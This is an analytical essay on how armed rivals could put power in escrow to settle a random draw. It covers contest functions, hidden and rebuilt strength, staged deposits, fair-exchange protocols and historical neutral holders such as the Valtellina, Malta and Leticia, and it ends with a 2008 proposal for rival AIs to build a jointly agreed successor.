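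A little hidden strength can be enough to make the loser fight. At s = 0.8, an agent that declared 100 units but had 115 would fight after losing, with a 35/215 chance of winning. If the winner had also hidden 15 units, q would be 35/230, or 0.152, and the loser would still just prefer to fight. If only the loser hid strength, 12 units would be enough. When agents deposit all 100 declared units, the loser needs about 36 hidden units before it prefers to fight. Rivals who can't inspect each other well can therefore partly compensate by depositing more than the minimum.

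### Why destroying weapons doesn't do the same job

Destroying the weapons, which looks simpler than storing them for a winner, doesn't reduce the loser's reason to fight. If both agents destroy 80 units, each has 20 left and q is back at 0.5. The loser may even have more reason to fight than it had with 100 units, because a war between two small arsenals would probably do less damage.

Under Tullock's formula, the odds of winning a war stay the same if both sides cut their strength by the same percentage. Under Hirshleifer's, they stay the same if both sides cut it by the same number of units. If the rivals are equally strong, either kind of cut leaves the odds even. Disarmament can make a war less destructive, but only an unequal change in strength gives the loser a reason to accept the draw.

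Destruction also makes cheating much more rewarding. Hiding 15 units raised q to 0.163 after a transfer, but it would raise q to 35/55, or 0.64, after both sides had destroyed 80 units. If both sides destroyed everything they had declared, a single hidden unit would be decisive under Tullock's formula.

As a compromise, the holder could return the winner's deposit and destroy the loser's. The winner would then have 100 units again instead of 180, which its neighbours may prefer. However, each agent would have to deposit about 82 per cent instead of 70, because the winner would no longer get the loser's units.

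### How much depends on the formula

If strength is squared (m = 2), depositing half is more than enough, since about 41 per cent would do. With half deposited, the loser's 50 units count as 2,500 and the winner's 150 as 22,500, so q is 0.10, compared with 0.25 under the proportional formula. If strength counts as its square root (m = 0.5), the agents have to deposit about 94 per cent.

Hirshleifer's formula is even less reassuring. A deposit of 43 per cent is enough when k = 0.02, but no deposit is large enough when k = 0.005. In the second case, the loser would fight even after handing over all 100 of its units and facing an opponent with 200, because it would still have a 27 per cent chance of winning. An armed movement that can disappear into the mountains may be in roughly this position.

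Nobody knows which formula fits a given pair of rivals. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, found very little research that estimates contest functions for war. The main dataset covers battles between 1600 and 1989, but most of its entries come from the Second World War. For those it records only the ratio between the two sides' strengths, so they can't be used to test a formula based on the difference. Hwang fitted a generalised version of the ratio formula to seventeenth-century European wars, and Jia compared the main formulas using data from professional basketball. A figure like 70 per cent therefore depends on an assumed formula, and rivals who drew lots based on it would be taking a considerable risk.

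### What the loser never deposited

Rotte and Schmidt, whose results Jia and Skaperdas reproduce, estimated how much skill and other factors helped attackers win these same battles. Better leadership raised the attacker's chance of success by about 45 percentage points, better morale by 27, better intelligence by 26 and better logistics by 20. A one-point rise in the ratio of attackers to defenders added about 5 percentage points, and better technology had no measurable effect.

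These estimates may exaggerate the effect of leadership and morale. Historians rated both when they already knew who had won, and could easily have overrated the winner's leadership as a result. Reiter and Stam, who used the same data, argue that the bias is modest, since otherwise the ratings would match the outcomes more closely. Even if the true effect of leadership were half as large as estimated, a count of weapons would be a poor guide to what the loser could still do.

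Contest functions can account for differences in effectiveness by giving each side's units a different weight. If better commanders make each of the loser's units count double, the agents in the example must deposit 84 per cent instead of 70. If the winner's units count double, 48 per cent is enough. The winner may well have that advantage, because it will usually be defending the stake, and defenders tend to do better than attackers of equal strength.

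### How fast the loser can rebuild

Rebuilt units have the same effect as hidden ones, but they arrive later. Suppose the loser in the example has kept 20 units and can make two more a month. After about six months, it has enough to make fighting worthwhile. If the winner builds at the same rate, the loser reaches that point only about a month later. To keep q at 0.15, the winner needs nearly six units for every one the loser has.

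#### Breakout time

Governments have the most experience measuring this for nuclear weapons. They use breakout time, which is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement let Iran keep thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but limited their number and Iran's stock of uranium so that breakout would take at least a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a former American official said the year was meant to give other countries time to respond. A winner could judge a deposit similarly, by comparing how long the loser would need to rebuild with how long the winner would need to notice and act.

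A loser that keeps half-finished material can rebuild much faster. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) explains that enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach the 90 per cent used in weapons. In 2013, when Iran had nearly a bomb's worth of 20 per cent material, it was two or three months from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

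The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. By May 2025, American intelligence estimated that Iran's breakout time was probably less than a week. State Department officials thought that a return to the old limits would lengthen it, but not to a full year, because Iranian engineers had learned to run better centrifuges.

American and Israeli bombing since June 2025 has destroyed a lot of equipment at Iran's nuclear plants, but it has also left outsiders less able to tell what Iran could still do. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, estimates that Iran has about 441 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to as much as 60 per cent. With further processing, that could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).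 Iran's foreign minister says the material is under the rubble. Iran still hadn't let inspectors return to the sites bombed in June 2025, or visit an enrichment plant it had declared that month, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

Breakout time is a limited measure even with inspectors in place. The one-year figure assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although American officials long thought it more likely to use secret ones. The figure also leaves out the work of turning the uranium into a bomb, which former officials thought could take another year. Nor does breakout time show whether a country intends to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association points out that Iran's breakout time fell sharply between 2019 and 2020 without any sign that its leaders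 had decided to build one. In the example, a short breakout time means that q could rise quickly, but whether the loser fights also depends on V and c.

#### Schelling's nervous world

The economist Thomas Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, suggested describing a government's capacity to produce weapons with a schedule of how many it could produce by what date, rather than with a single number. As a comparison, he said that Switzerland doesn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. The United States took about five years to build its first two nuclear weapons, whereas India, which has built them before, might need a few weeks.

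Schelling's essay warned against abolishing nuclear weapons. A dozen countries would still have the knowledge and people to rebuild them, and each would keep plans to do so at short notice. Inspectors couldn't rule out hidden material, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in a refrigerator's freezer compartment. If a big war seemed likely, every government would have to assume that the others were already rebuilding. The first to finish could bomb its rivals' laboratories, or threaten to do so unless they let its inspectors in. Schelling expected this to make every crisis a nuclear crisis.

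Schelling was describing the row of the table in which both sides destroy their weapons, in the extreme case where almost none are left. A few rebuilt weapons matter so much in that case because nobody else has any. After a transfer they would matter much less, because the winner would already have a large arsenal. His argument therefore counts more against equal disarmament than against escrow, though rivals who chose escrow for this reason would have to live with a heavily armed winner.

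#### Rebuilding computing power

Companies can build data centres faster than navies can build warships. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take twelve. A loser with money and access to chips could therefore replace a deposited data centre within a year, which is about the breakout time the Iran agreement aimed for. It might need less time if it had undeclared chips, which are hard to detect.

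The time the loser needs to rebuild can also shrink while nothing seems to change. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development during which both sides' best models stay the same but installed computing power keeps growing. The side that is behind could therefore close the gap between the models faster with each month. If an inspection on the day of the draw found that the loser needed a year to rebuild, the same inspection two years later might find that it needed three months.

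### What allies add

Allied strength works like hidden strength if the ally is fighting for the loser. With 80 per cent deposited, an ally that brings 40 units raises the loser's side to 60 out of 240, or 0.25, and the loser fights. An ally that wants the stake for itself makes the loser's position worse. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, extend the formulas to several sides by adding every side's strength to the bottom of the fraction. The loser then has 20 units out of 240, or 0.083, compared with 0.1 when it faces the winner alone.

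Neither rival can deposit its allies, because it doesn't own them. The rivals could ask the likely allies to sign the agreement, or deposit enough to outweigh them. But a bigger deposit leaves each rival more exposed to everyone outside the agreement. Chadefaux finds that bargains in which states trade away some of their strength can break down when there are more than two players.

### Wrecking the stake

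A loser with no chance of taking a power station may still be able to blow it up. The condition qV > c leaves out this possibility because it includes only what the loser could win. Contest functions can allow for a fight that nobody wins. Jia and colleagues describe a version with an extra player, Nature, whose strength is fixed. If Nature wins, neither side gets the stake, so adding Nature lowers both sides' chances of getting it.

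Suppose the loser could destroy the stake with certainty, at a cost of 15. The winner would pay up to 100 to prevent this, so the loser might demand a large payment to leave the stake alone. If the stake were a painting, the winner could reasonably refuse, because carrying out the threat would cost the loser 15 and gain it nothing. But if the stake is an arsenal or a data centre, and the loser expects the winner to use it to do the loser more than 15 worth of harm, destroying it is worthwhile even if the winner refuses to pay.

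A bigger deposit does little to prevent sabotage, since wrecking something usually takes far less strength than capturing it. The type of asset matters more. A saboteur can disable a data centre by cutting its power or cooling, but can't blow up a block of voting shares. Collecting the deposits in one place may even help a saboteur. Schelling raised this objection to "strategic escrow", a proposal to take nuclear warheads off their missiles and store them at a distance under international supervision. An enemy could then disable a missile by hitting the missile itself, the stored warhead or the road between them.

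### What protects the loser from the winner

Weakening the loser makes it less able to renege, but also less able to stop the winner from demanding more than the stake. Barbara Walter has made this argument about civil wars, where fighters who hand in their weapons can no longer enforce the promises they received in return.

To see how serious the conflict is in the example, suppose the loser has other possessions worth R to the winner, and that attacking to get them would also cost the winner 15. The winner's chance of success is 1 − q, so it attacks if (1 − q)R is more than 15. Before the draw, the odds are even, so it would attack only for possessions worth more than 30. At s = 0.8, it wins nine times out of ten, so it would attack for anything worth more than about 17.

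Now suppose that everything else the loser owns is worth R = 20 to the winner. To be safe from a second attack, the loser needs q to be at least 0.25, so the agents can deposit at most half of their strength. But the loser accepts the result of the draw only if they deposit at least 70 per cent. No deposit can satisfy both conditions unless R is below about 18, which is small next to a stake of 100. A different contest function doesn't help, because it only changes the size of the deposit that produces given odds, and no odds satisfy both conditions. A higher cost of fighting does help. If a fight cost each side 30, a suitable deposit would exist as long as R was below about 43.

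A winner may become stronger with each possession it takes. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) models two states that bargain repeatedly over territory, where each state's current share determines its odds of winning a later war. The stronger state can't commit to not asking for more later. If a little territory changes the odds a lot, the state that starts out weaker gives up territory in small steps until it has little or nothing left. If territory changes the odds only a little, the demands stop once the two states reach a rough balance.

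With a steep contest function, such as one in which strength counts squared, rivals can settle a draw with a smaller deposit, but the winner can also turn a small gain into a large advantage in the next dispute. A side that foresees this may refuse to deposit anything, even though it would have accepted the result of the draw if it had trusted the winner to demand nothing more.

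## Can power be handed over in steps without starting the fight?

Deposits take time, and whichever rival hands over first is weaker until the other follows. In the example with two agents, A and B, the loser accepts the draw only if each has deposited at least 70 of its 100 units. If A hands over 70 units before B has moved, A's remaining 30 face B's 100, and B would win a fight 77 per cent of the time. With a stake of 100 and a cost of 15, attacking is then worth about 62 to B, while waiting for a fair draw is worth 50. Both agents can work this out, so neither will go first.

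The obvious remedy is to put power in escrow a little at a time. States that give up territory to a rival face nearly the same problem, and political scientists have worked out when doing so in small steps avoids war.

### Slices small enough to accept

In Fearon's model of bargaining over territory, state 1 holds a share x of the land, and its chance of winning a war is p(x). In each period, state 1 demands a new division, and state 2 can accept or fight. If state 2 fights straight away, the odds still depend on the old division, because state 1 hasn't had time to turn its gains into strength. If state 2 accepts, it enjoys its remaining land for another period but will face worse odds if it has to fight later.

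War never occurs in this model if the states can divide the land as finely as they like and p is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in territory produces only a tiny change in the odds. State 1 can then always find a demand that state 2 only slightly prefers to war. State 1 would rather make that demand than start a war, because war is costly.

In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land. State 1 then gains c₂(1 − δ)² each year, where c₂ is state 2's cost of war and δ is the discount factor, the weight a state gives to next year's benefits compared with this year's. If δ is 0.9 and a war would cost state 2 as much as a year's benefits from all the land, the slice is 1 × 0.1², or 1 per cent of the land a year. At that rate, state 2 would lose everything in about fifty years without a war if it started with half the land. If land had no effect on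 strength, state 1 would take 10 per cent at once and then stop.

Rivals who put power in escrow step by step can avoid this slow ruin, because both give up power and each deposit can restore the balance that the previous one upset.

### When one step is too large

The peace can break down if a single concession greatly changes the odds of winning a war. Fearon imagines two capitals with a river halfway between them, where a state that loses its own bank can no longer defend itself. State 2 has no small concession to offer, because giving up even a narrow strip of its bank decides the next war. Both states would be better off if state 1 could credibly promise not to exploit the crossing, but it can't. The Golan Heights are a real example of such territory. Land that can only be handed over in large pieces causes the same problem, because each transfer greatly changes the odds.

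A jump leads to war only if one state is already dissatisfied, meaning it would rather fight at the present odds than keep the present division for ever. Fearon finds that, if both states are equally good at turning land into strength, one is dissatisfied when power is moderately out of balance. Rough equals have too little to gain from a war. When one state has nearly everything, it has little left to win, and the smaller state has little chance of winning a war. Two equal rivals who deposit in turns start in the range where neither is dissatisfied, but each deposit takes them out of it until the other side matches it.

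Powell gives a more general condition. Let T be the total value of what the two sides have to divide, now and later, and let M₁ and M₂ be what each could expect to secure by fighting. Since fighting destroys something, M₁ and M₂ add up to less than T, and the difference is the bargaining surplus. If side 1 is about to become stronger, bargaining fails when

δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > T − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

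The left-hand side of the condition measures the shift in power, and the right-hand side is the surplus. Side 2 is strong today, so side 1 must offer it at least M₂ to prevent an attack. Part of that offer is a promise about the future, which side 1 will break if it could by then get more from fighting. If the shift is larger than the surplus, side 1 can't credibly promise as much as M₂, and side 2 attacks while it is still strong.

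If both sides care a great deal about the future and war destroys a fraction d of the value at stake, bargaining fails when one side's chance of winning shifts by more than d/(1 − d) in one step. With d = 0.2, that is 25 percentage points. Powell finds the same threshold for a first-strike advantage, measured as the difference between a side's chance of winning if it attacks and if it is attacked. Deciding to keep talking shifts power because it gives the rival the opportunity to strike first.

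Powell's condition also corrects Fearon's model, in which a jump in power of any size can cause war between patient states. Fearon treats the damage from war as a one-time loss, which becomes negligible beside a long future. If war instead destroys a fraction of all later benefits, only a fairly large jump is sure to cause war. Rivals can therefore tolerate some unevenness in their deposits, and more when war would be very destructive.

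### Strength that is also worth having

Chadefaux asked why a state that is about to become stronger doesn't give up some of its future strength in advance. In his model, two states bargain over territory for two periods. If they can bargain only over territory, a large enough shift in power causes war. If they can also bargain over objects such as cannons, which affect the odds of winning but have no other value to either side, they always avoid war, however large or fast the shift would have been (Proposition 2). The rising state hands over enough cannons to keep its rival's future odds acceptable, and it loses nothing else by doing so.

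Chadefaux argues that the United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct conflict in the Cuban missile crisis by negotiating over the missiles themselves, which would have greatly increased Soviet bargaining power once they were operational. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept his rebuilt navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack.

His Proposition 3 covers objects that are both a benefit and a source of strength. War can occur over these objects if the two sides value the future differently, even when the odds of winning change smoothly. Fearon assumed that both sides valued the future equally when he derived his peaceful result.

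An example with invented numbers shows why. Territory yields 100 a year for two years, and a war costs each side 5. State A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today, but state B is growing, and A's chance next year will be 40 per cent if it holds 65 or 70 per cent of the land. By fighting now, A can expect 0.6 × 200 − 5 = 115. If it waits, it can get 45 next year, because B will settle for the 55 it could expect from a war. A therefore needs at least 115 − 45 = 70 this year to stay peaceful.

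If B cares about both years equally, it agrees, because it gets 30 now and 55 later, a total of 85, compared with 75 from a war. But if B cares only about this year, the 30 is less than the 35 it could expect from fighting, so it refuses and A attacks.

Territory belongs under Proposition 3 because it provides food and tax revenue as well as supporting armies. Compute does too, because a data centre earns money from customers and the same chips can train a stronger model or run an attack. A company that expects to run out of cash in six months will give up much less of this year's computing power for future safety than a government will. Warheads are much closer to Chadefaux's cannons, although a government may value them for prestige.

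The holder could try to separate the two uses of compute by keeping the chips, renting them to neutral customers and sending the income to the depositor, who would lose the strength but keep the revenue. But money is Chadefaux's own example of something that serves as both benefit and capability, and the depositor could spend the rent on other chips. The separation works only as far as the agreement also controls what the depositor buys.

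### Depositing in rounds

The two agents can deposit in rounds as long as no unmatched deposit makes attacking worth more than waiting. Waiting is worth 50 to each of them if both expect a fair draw and expect the loser to accept it. When A deposits D units first, B's chance of winning a fight is 100/(200 − D). B is tempted to attack only if that chance is above 0.65, because 0.65 × 100 − 15 = 50, so the first deposit can be at most about 46 units.

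| What has happened | A's units | B's units | Value to B of attacking now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 100 | 35 |
| A deposits 46 | 54 | 100 | 50 |
| B matches | 54 | 54 | 35 |
| A deposits 25 | 29 | 54 | 50 |
| B matches | 29 | 29 | 35 |

The second deposit has to be smaller than the first because each unit counts for more when fewer are left. After two rounds both agents have deposited 71 units, just over the 70 they need, and they can hold the draw. If strength counts squared, the first deposit can be only about 27 units, but two rounds are still enough because the agents need to deposit only about 41 per cent in total.

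These are the largest steps that avoid a fight, and they leave no room for error. With seven rounds of ten units each, attacking is never worth more than about 42 to B. But more rounds take longer, and the series has to outlast the leaders who agreed to it. In 1930, Japan's prime minister Hamaguchi signed a naval limitation agreement that many right-wing politicians and the army regarded as treason, and someone later tried to assassinate him.

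The calculation depends on waiting being worth 50 to B. If B starts to doubt that the loser will accept the draw, waiting is worth only the 35 it could get from a fight between equals, and even a one-unit deposit by A gives B a reason to attack. The agents therefore need to know before they begin that they can reach 70, because an obstacle in the last round makes the first round dangerous too.

The calculation also treats a fight as one gamble in which the winner takes everything. Leventoğlu and Slantchev's *The Armed Peace* (2006) counts 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 that ended short of total victory. It models war as a series of battles in which a surprise attack helps only in the first. In this model, a large shift in power causes war only if the attacked side can't convincingly threaten to fight on long enough to make the attack a mistake. The threat is often unconvincing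 because both sides would want to settle soon after the attack. A's 54 units therefore protect it less well if B expects A to make peace after one defeat.

#### A data centre that nobody can split

Now suppose that 60 of each agent's 100 units are a single data centre, which it can only hand over whole. The agents can't reach 70 without depositing both centres. If A hands its centre over first, it has 40 units left against B's 100. B's chance of winning rises to 71 per cent and attacking is worth 56, so B attacks instead of waiting for a draw worth 50.

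Depositing smaller things first makes this worse. If each agent has already deposited 20 other units, A drops from 80 units to 20 when it hands over its centre, and attacking is then worth 65 to B. If the draw is fair and the agents deposit one thing at a time, no order of deposits gets both centres into escrow safely.

If only A's units come in such a large piece, B can go first. B deposits 40 units, which leaves A with 100 against B's 60 and makes attacking worth 47.5 to A. Then A hands over its centre, which leaves A with 40 against B's 60 and makes attacking worth 45 to B. Both figures are below 50, and the agents can finish in small steps.

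When both have a data centre, they can still change the odds of the draw. A could offer B a 57 per cent chance of winning the stake in return for letting A go first. Waiting would then be worth 57 to B, slightly more than attacking. A would accept, since its 43 per cent chance is better than the 35 it could expect from fighting at the start.

In the example, Powell's condition allows a centre of at most 75 units to be handed over. The surplus is 30, the two agents' combined losses from fighting. Handing over the 60-unit centre lowers A's odds by about 21 percentage points, which is worth 21, less than the surplus. An 80-unit centre would lower them by 33, more than the surplus, and no odds could then satisfy both agents.

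### Handing over at the same moment

If both agents could hand over their data centres at the same instant, each would drop from 100 units to 40 and the odds would stay even. Attacking would be worth 35 throughout, and the agents wouldn't need small steps or altered odds. But taking over a data centre means replacing the guards, changing the passwords and sending the old staff home, and one handover will probably finish before the other.

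Computer scientists call the digital version of this problem fair exchange. Two parties want to swap electronic items so that either both get what they want or no honest party loses anything valuable. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner explain in *Fair Exchange* that a swap over a network can't be truly simultaneous, because an item consists of many bits, which take time to send, and either party can stop partway.

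They also describe a proof from 1980, by Even and Yacobi, that two distrustful parties, A and B, can't solve the problem alone. If a method took n rounds of messages, and A received enough of B's item to use it only in round n, B would take part in that round only if it already had enough of A's item. But then B could have stopped one round earlier, when it could use A's item but A couldn't use B's, so the method wouldn't be fair. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange requires a participant whom everyone trusts beforehand, even when messages arrive on a known schedule.

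In the simplest solution, both parties send their items to a trustee, who checks them and passes them on. This works well for files, which the sender can copy first. It works much less well for chips, because their owner is weaker as soon as they are shipped.

Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed a more efficient version for swapping digital signatures, called optimistic because the trustee acts only if someone cheats or a computer crashes. Rivals could use it to sign an escrow agreement. However, *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, by Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues, shows that in any fair and timely protocol of this kind, a party that behaves optimistically gives its opponent an advantage. The trustee also needs a lot of power. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) describes it as having absolute authority, and when one party complains that the other hasn't sent its share,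 the trustee makes the other comply. For two armed states, the trustee would have to be able to force a great power to hand over its missiles.

Blockchains seem to avoid the need for a trustee. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) explains the atomic swap, which lets two parties, A and B, exchange tokens on different blockchains. A locks its tokens in a contract that pays B if B supplies a secret number, which only A knows at first. B locks its own tokens in a contract that pays A for the same number. To collect B's tokens, A has to reveal the number publicly, and B then uses it to collect A's. If either party gives up, the other can take its own tokens back after a deadline.

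The blockchains act as the trustee here, because they hold both deposits and enforce the deadlines. *DEXO* (2025), a design for trading data, describes smart contracts in fair exchange as filling that role. But *PriME-Deal* (2026) points out that a smart contract can't force someone outside the blockchain to reveal a secret, so instant delivery of a decryption key in return for a valid proof still requires a trusted third party.

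Rivals can still borrow a rule from Pagnia and colleagues, who recommend that if the trustee can revoke one party's item, that party should send it first, since the trustee can undo the transfer if nothing comes back. Votes and bank accounts are revocable in this way, because a registrar or a bank can restore them within hours. The holder can also return chips or weapons if the other side fails to match them, but that may take weeks, and the depositor is exposed until they arrive. If the holder could return A's units before B's attack succeeded, B would gain little by attacking between deposits. Keeping the store close to the depositor therefore makes the handover safer, but it also makes it easier for the loser to seize the deposit after the draw.

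## Who could hold a source of power without taking it?

Once each agent has deposited 80 of its 100 units, the holder is the strongest party in the dispute, with 160 units to each rival's 20. If it keeps the deposits and tries to take the stake itself, its chance of winning is 160/200, or 0.8, even against both rivals together, so it can expect to gain 0.8 × 100 − 15 = 65. An honest holder gets only its fee, so the holder does better by cheating unless the fee, or whatever else it would lose by cheating, is worth about two-thirds of the stake.

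A smaller deposit tempts the holder less, but here a deposit small enough to keep the holder honest is too small for the loser to accept the result. If each agent deposits a share s of its units, the holder has that same share of all the units in the dispute, and gains by cheating whenever 100s is more than 15. The holder stays honest only if the agents deposit at most 15 per cent, while the loser accepts the result only if they deposit at least 70 per cent. Both conditions can hold only if a fight costs at least a third of the value of the stake. If a fight cost 40, any deposit between 20 and 40 per cent would satisfy both.

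### The holder's dilemma

The rivals could choose a holder that cannot use the deposit, such as a charity with a warehouse. But the holder would need guards, because the loser may try to storm the warehouse before the winner has collected. If the loser's 20 units get in, the loser will have 180 units against the winner's 20 and a 90 per cent chance of taking the stake. Suppose the raid and the fight afterwards cost the loser 15 in all. The raid is then worth trying unless its chance of success is below one in six, which would take guards with 100 units.

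Guards with 100 units are themselves a danger, because the rivals have only 40 units left between them. The guards could take the stake with a probability of about 0.71, for an expected gain of 56, without opening the warehouse. The holder's dilemma is that a holder too weak to use the deposit may also be too weak to defend it, while one strong enough to defend it can use that strength for itself. UN troops guarding a weapons depot face some version of this dilemma, and so would a small country hosting a great power's chips.

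A holder that was already much stronger than both rivals may be safer. With 1,000 units of its own, it could have taken the stake before anyone deposited anything, for an expected gain of 68. Holding the deposits raises that gain only to 82. Since it hasn't taken the stake so far, it presumably has reasons worth more than 68 to leave it alone, and reasons worth just over 82 would be enough to restrain it once it holds the deposits. Two small states can look for a great power to act as holder, but two great powers have no such option because nobody is much stronger than they are.

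### Pledges the holder doesn't want

Companies that exchange pledges have a milder form of this problem. A supplier may refuse to build a factory for one customer's orders unless the customer puts up something it would lose by cancelling. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) calls such pledges hostages and warns that the supplier may look for a pretext to keep them. The best hostage is therefore one that its owner values and the receiver doesn't. In his example, a king who loves two daughters equally should send the ugly one, because the other side has less reason to keep her.

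A pledge also fails if its owner values it too little. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells how King Stephen of England took John Marshal's son William as a guarantee that John would surrender his castle. John used the delay to bring in supplies and hire troops. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he could make more sons, and Stephen couldn't bring himself to do it.

People usually make better pledges than William did, because they matter to their families and are of little use to anyone else. *The Giving of Hostages* (2016) describes how the Cold War superpowers might have exchanged human hostages as a different approach to nuclear deterrence. Power rarely fits Williamson's description. A government values an arsenal for what it can do, and the arsenal can do nearly the same for whoever holds it.

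The holder's temptation also depends on how much it values the stake. In the example, a holder with 160 units would have no reason to cheat if it valued the stake at less than about 19 instead of 100. Such a holder is easier to find when the stake is a shrine or a stretch of border than when it is computing power, which almost everyone can use.

Rivals can sometimes make the deposit less useful to the holder by handing over only a vital part of each asset. If they keep their rifles and deposit the bolts, the holder has nothing it can fire. But if the two sides use different rifles, the winner can't use the loser's bolts either, so it gets back its own strength without adding the loser's. The agents would then need the larger deposit of about 82 per cent, as they would if the holder destroyed the loser's units. The loser must also be unable to make or buy new bolts.

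### Three territories in neutral hands

Governments have several times agreed to leave disputed territory with a third party, though not because they had drawn lots for it.

#### The Valtellina, 1623

The Valtellina is an Alpine valley that connected Spanish Milan with the lands of the Austrian Habsburgs, and Spain needed it to move troops north. Its Catholic inhabitants were ruled by the Grisons, a league dominated by Protestants. Spain encouraged a revolt there in 1620 and took control of the valley. In February 1623 France, Venice and Savoy formed an alliance to force Spain out. Spain then agreed to hand the forts to Pope Gregory XV, who would hold them until the powers had settled the valley's future. The pope's brother led the papal garrisons in.

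France had reason to doubt this holder, since Spain had a lot of influence in Rome. Gregory died within months, and the forts passed to a new pope, Urban VIII. Cardinal Richelieu came to power in France in 1624, and that November 5,000 to 6,000 French troops entered the valley and quickly drove the papal garrisons out. Urban began to raise 6,000 men to retake the valley. A force that size might have deterred the French if it had been there from the start.

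France and Spain settled the matter between themselves at Monzón in March 1626. The treaty put papal troops back into the forts and required that the forts be demolished. Historians still disagree about which side it favoured. Spain had found the pope acceptable as a holder because his army was small, but that also made it easy for France to push him aside.

#### Malta, 1802

The plan for Malta failed before the intended holder, the Knights of St John, received the island. British troops had occupied Malta since the French garrison surrendered in 1800. Under the Treaty of Amiens of March 1802, Britain had three months after ratification to leave and return the island to the Knights. This Catholic military order had ruled Malta for more than 250 years, but had surrendered it to Napoleon in 1798 after only a few days. Because the Knights had few troops left, 2,000 Neapolitan soldiers were to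 help garrison the island for at least a year. Six powers, including Britain and France, were to guarantee its independence. The Knights were to keep Malta so that neither Britain nor France could use it, and the treaty didn't provide for a later release to either.

The British never handed over the forts. They argued that Russia and Prussia hadn't given the promised guarantee, and that the Knights had lost much of the income they needed to defend the island. They also objected that, since the treaty, France had expanded in Italy and intervened in Switzerland. In the spring of 1803 Britain demanded to keep Malta for ten years. France proposed that Russia, Austria or Prussia hold it instead. By May Britain and France were at war again, and Britain kept Malta until 1964.

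Britain may simply have wanted Malta as a naval base. But the Knights' weakness gave it a respectable argument for staying, because leaving the island to them might have meant leaving it to France.

#### Leticia, 1933

Leticia, a small port on the Amazon, turned out better. Peru had ceded it to Colombia in a 1922 treaty, and in September 1932 armed Peruvians seized it. Peru's government backed them, and the two countries fought along the nearby rivers. Then an assassin killed Peru's president, whose successor was more willing to settle. In May 1933 both governments accepted a League of Nations plan. Under the plan, a commission of three officers, from the United States, Brazil and Spain, would run Leticia in Colombia's name for at most a year while the two countries negotiated.

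The commission took over in June 1933, with a small guard of Colombian soldiers under its orders. In May 1934 Peru confirmed the border of 1922, and in June the commission handed the town to Colombia.

The League had no use for an Amazon port, so it gained nothing by staying. It also could hardly have refused to leave, because its only soldiers came from Colombia, which was going to receive the town. Those soldiers couldn't have stopped a determined Peruvian attack, but Peru's new government wanted to withdraw, and giving the town to the League was less humiliating than giving it to Colombia.

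Leticia is only a partial precedent for a random draw, because the plan left little doubt about who would get the town. If a coin toss had still been going to decide that, Peru probably wouldn't have accepted Colombian guards. The town also added little to either country's strength, whereas the Valtellina and Malta mattered to the military plans of great powers.

Neither the papacy nor the League tried to keep what it held. This is weak evidence that holders are honest, since the rivals had chosen holders that couldn't have kept it.

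### Several holders who must act together

Malta's independence had six guarantors so that it wouldn't rest on one power's word. Rivals can likewise require several holders to agree before anyone opens the store. Suppose there are five holders, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. If any three can open the store, the chance that enough are corrupt to steal the deposit is about 0.9 per cent.

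If all five must agree, that chance falls to 0.001 per cent. But a single corrupt holder can then block the release, which may be all the loser needs, and there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of the five is corrupt. An agreement that needs many signatures gives a reluctant party more chances to find one missing, and Britain used the missing guarantees in much this way.

A store with five keys also doesn't restrain anyone who can break down the door. The rivals can guard against force by dividing the deposit itself among several holders. If five holders have 32 units each and one keeps its share, it has 32 of the 200 units, assuming everyone else combines against it. Cheating then gains it only 16 − 15 = 1, and with six holders it gains nothing. Two of the six acting together could still gain about 12, so it helps if the holders distrust one another.

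A divided deposit is harder to defend, however, because the loser can attack the weakest store. The rivals also can't spread a single data centre over six countries.

### A holder that can destroy the deposit but not use it

The rivals could also give the holder a way to destroy the deposit but no way to use it. For weapons, the holder might have explosive charges under the warehouse but no trained crews. For encrypted model weights, it might hold part of the key, which it could delete but couldn't use alone to unlock the weights.

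If the loser attacks the store, destroying both deposits would be a mistake. It would make the odds even again, so the loser would be glad to set off the charges.

The holder should therefore destroy only the loser's units and return the winner's, which prevents a fight if the deposits are large enough. This requires separate stores, and the holder must know during an attack who won the draw and who is attacking.

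A holder with this power can still extort money. If it destroyed both deposits, the winner would have an even fight worth 35 instead of a stake worth 100, so the winner would pay up to 65 to prevent it. The threat is less believable because the holder gains nothing by carrying it out, but a reckless holder could do a lot of harm.

### A holder that the rivals build themselves

Rivals who can't find a suitable holder might build one. Two AIs, unlike two kings, could in principle agree on the goals they give it.

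The proposal dates from 2008, when Tim Freeman and Wei Dai discussed cooperation between AIs on SL4, a mailing list about advanced technology. An AI that wants to make a binding promise could show its rival a program, but the rival has no easy way to check that the AI really runs it. Freeman suggested that both AIs watch the construction of a new AI that runs a program they have agreed on. The AI making the promise would then give the new one everything it owned and shut down.

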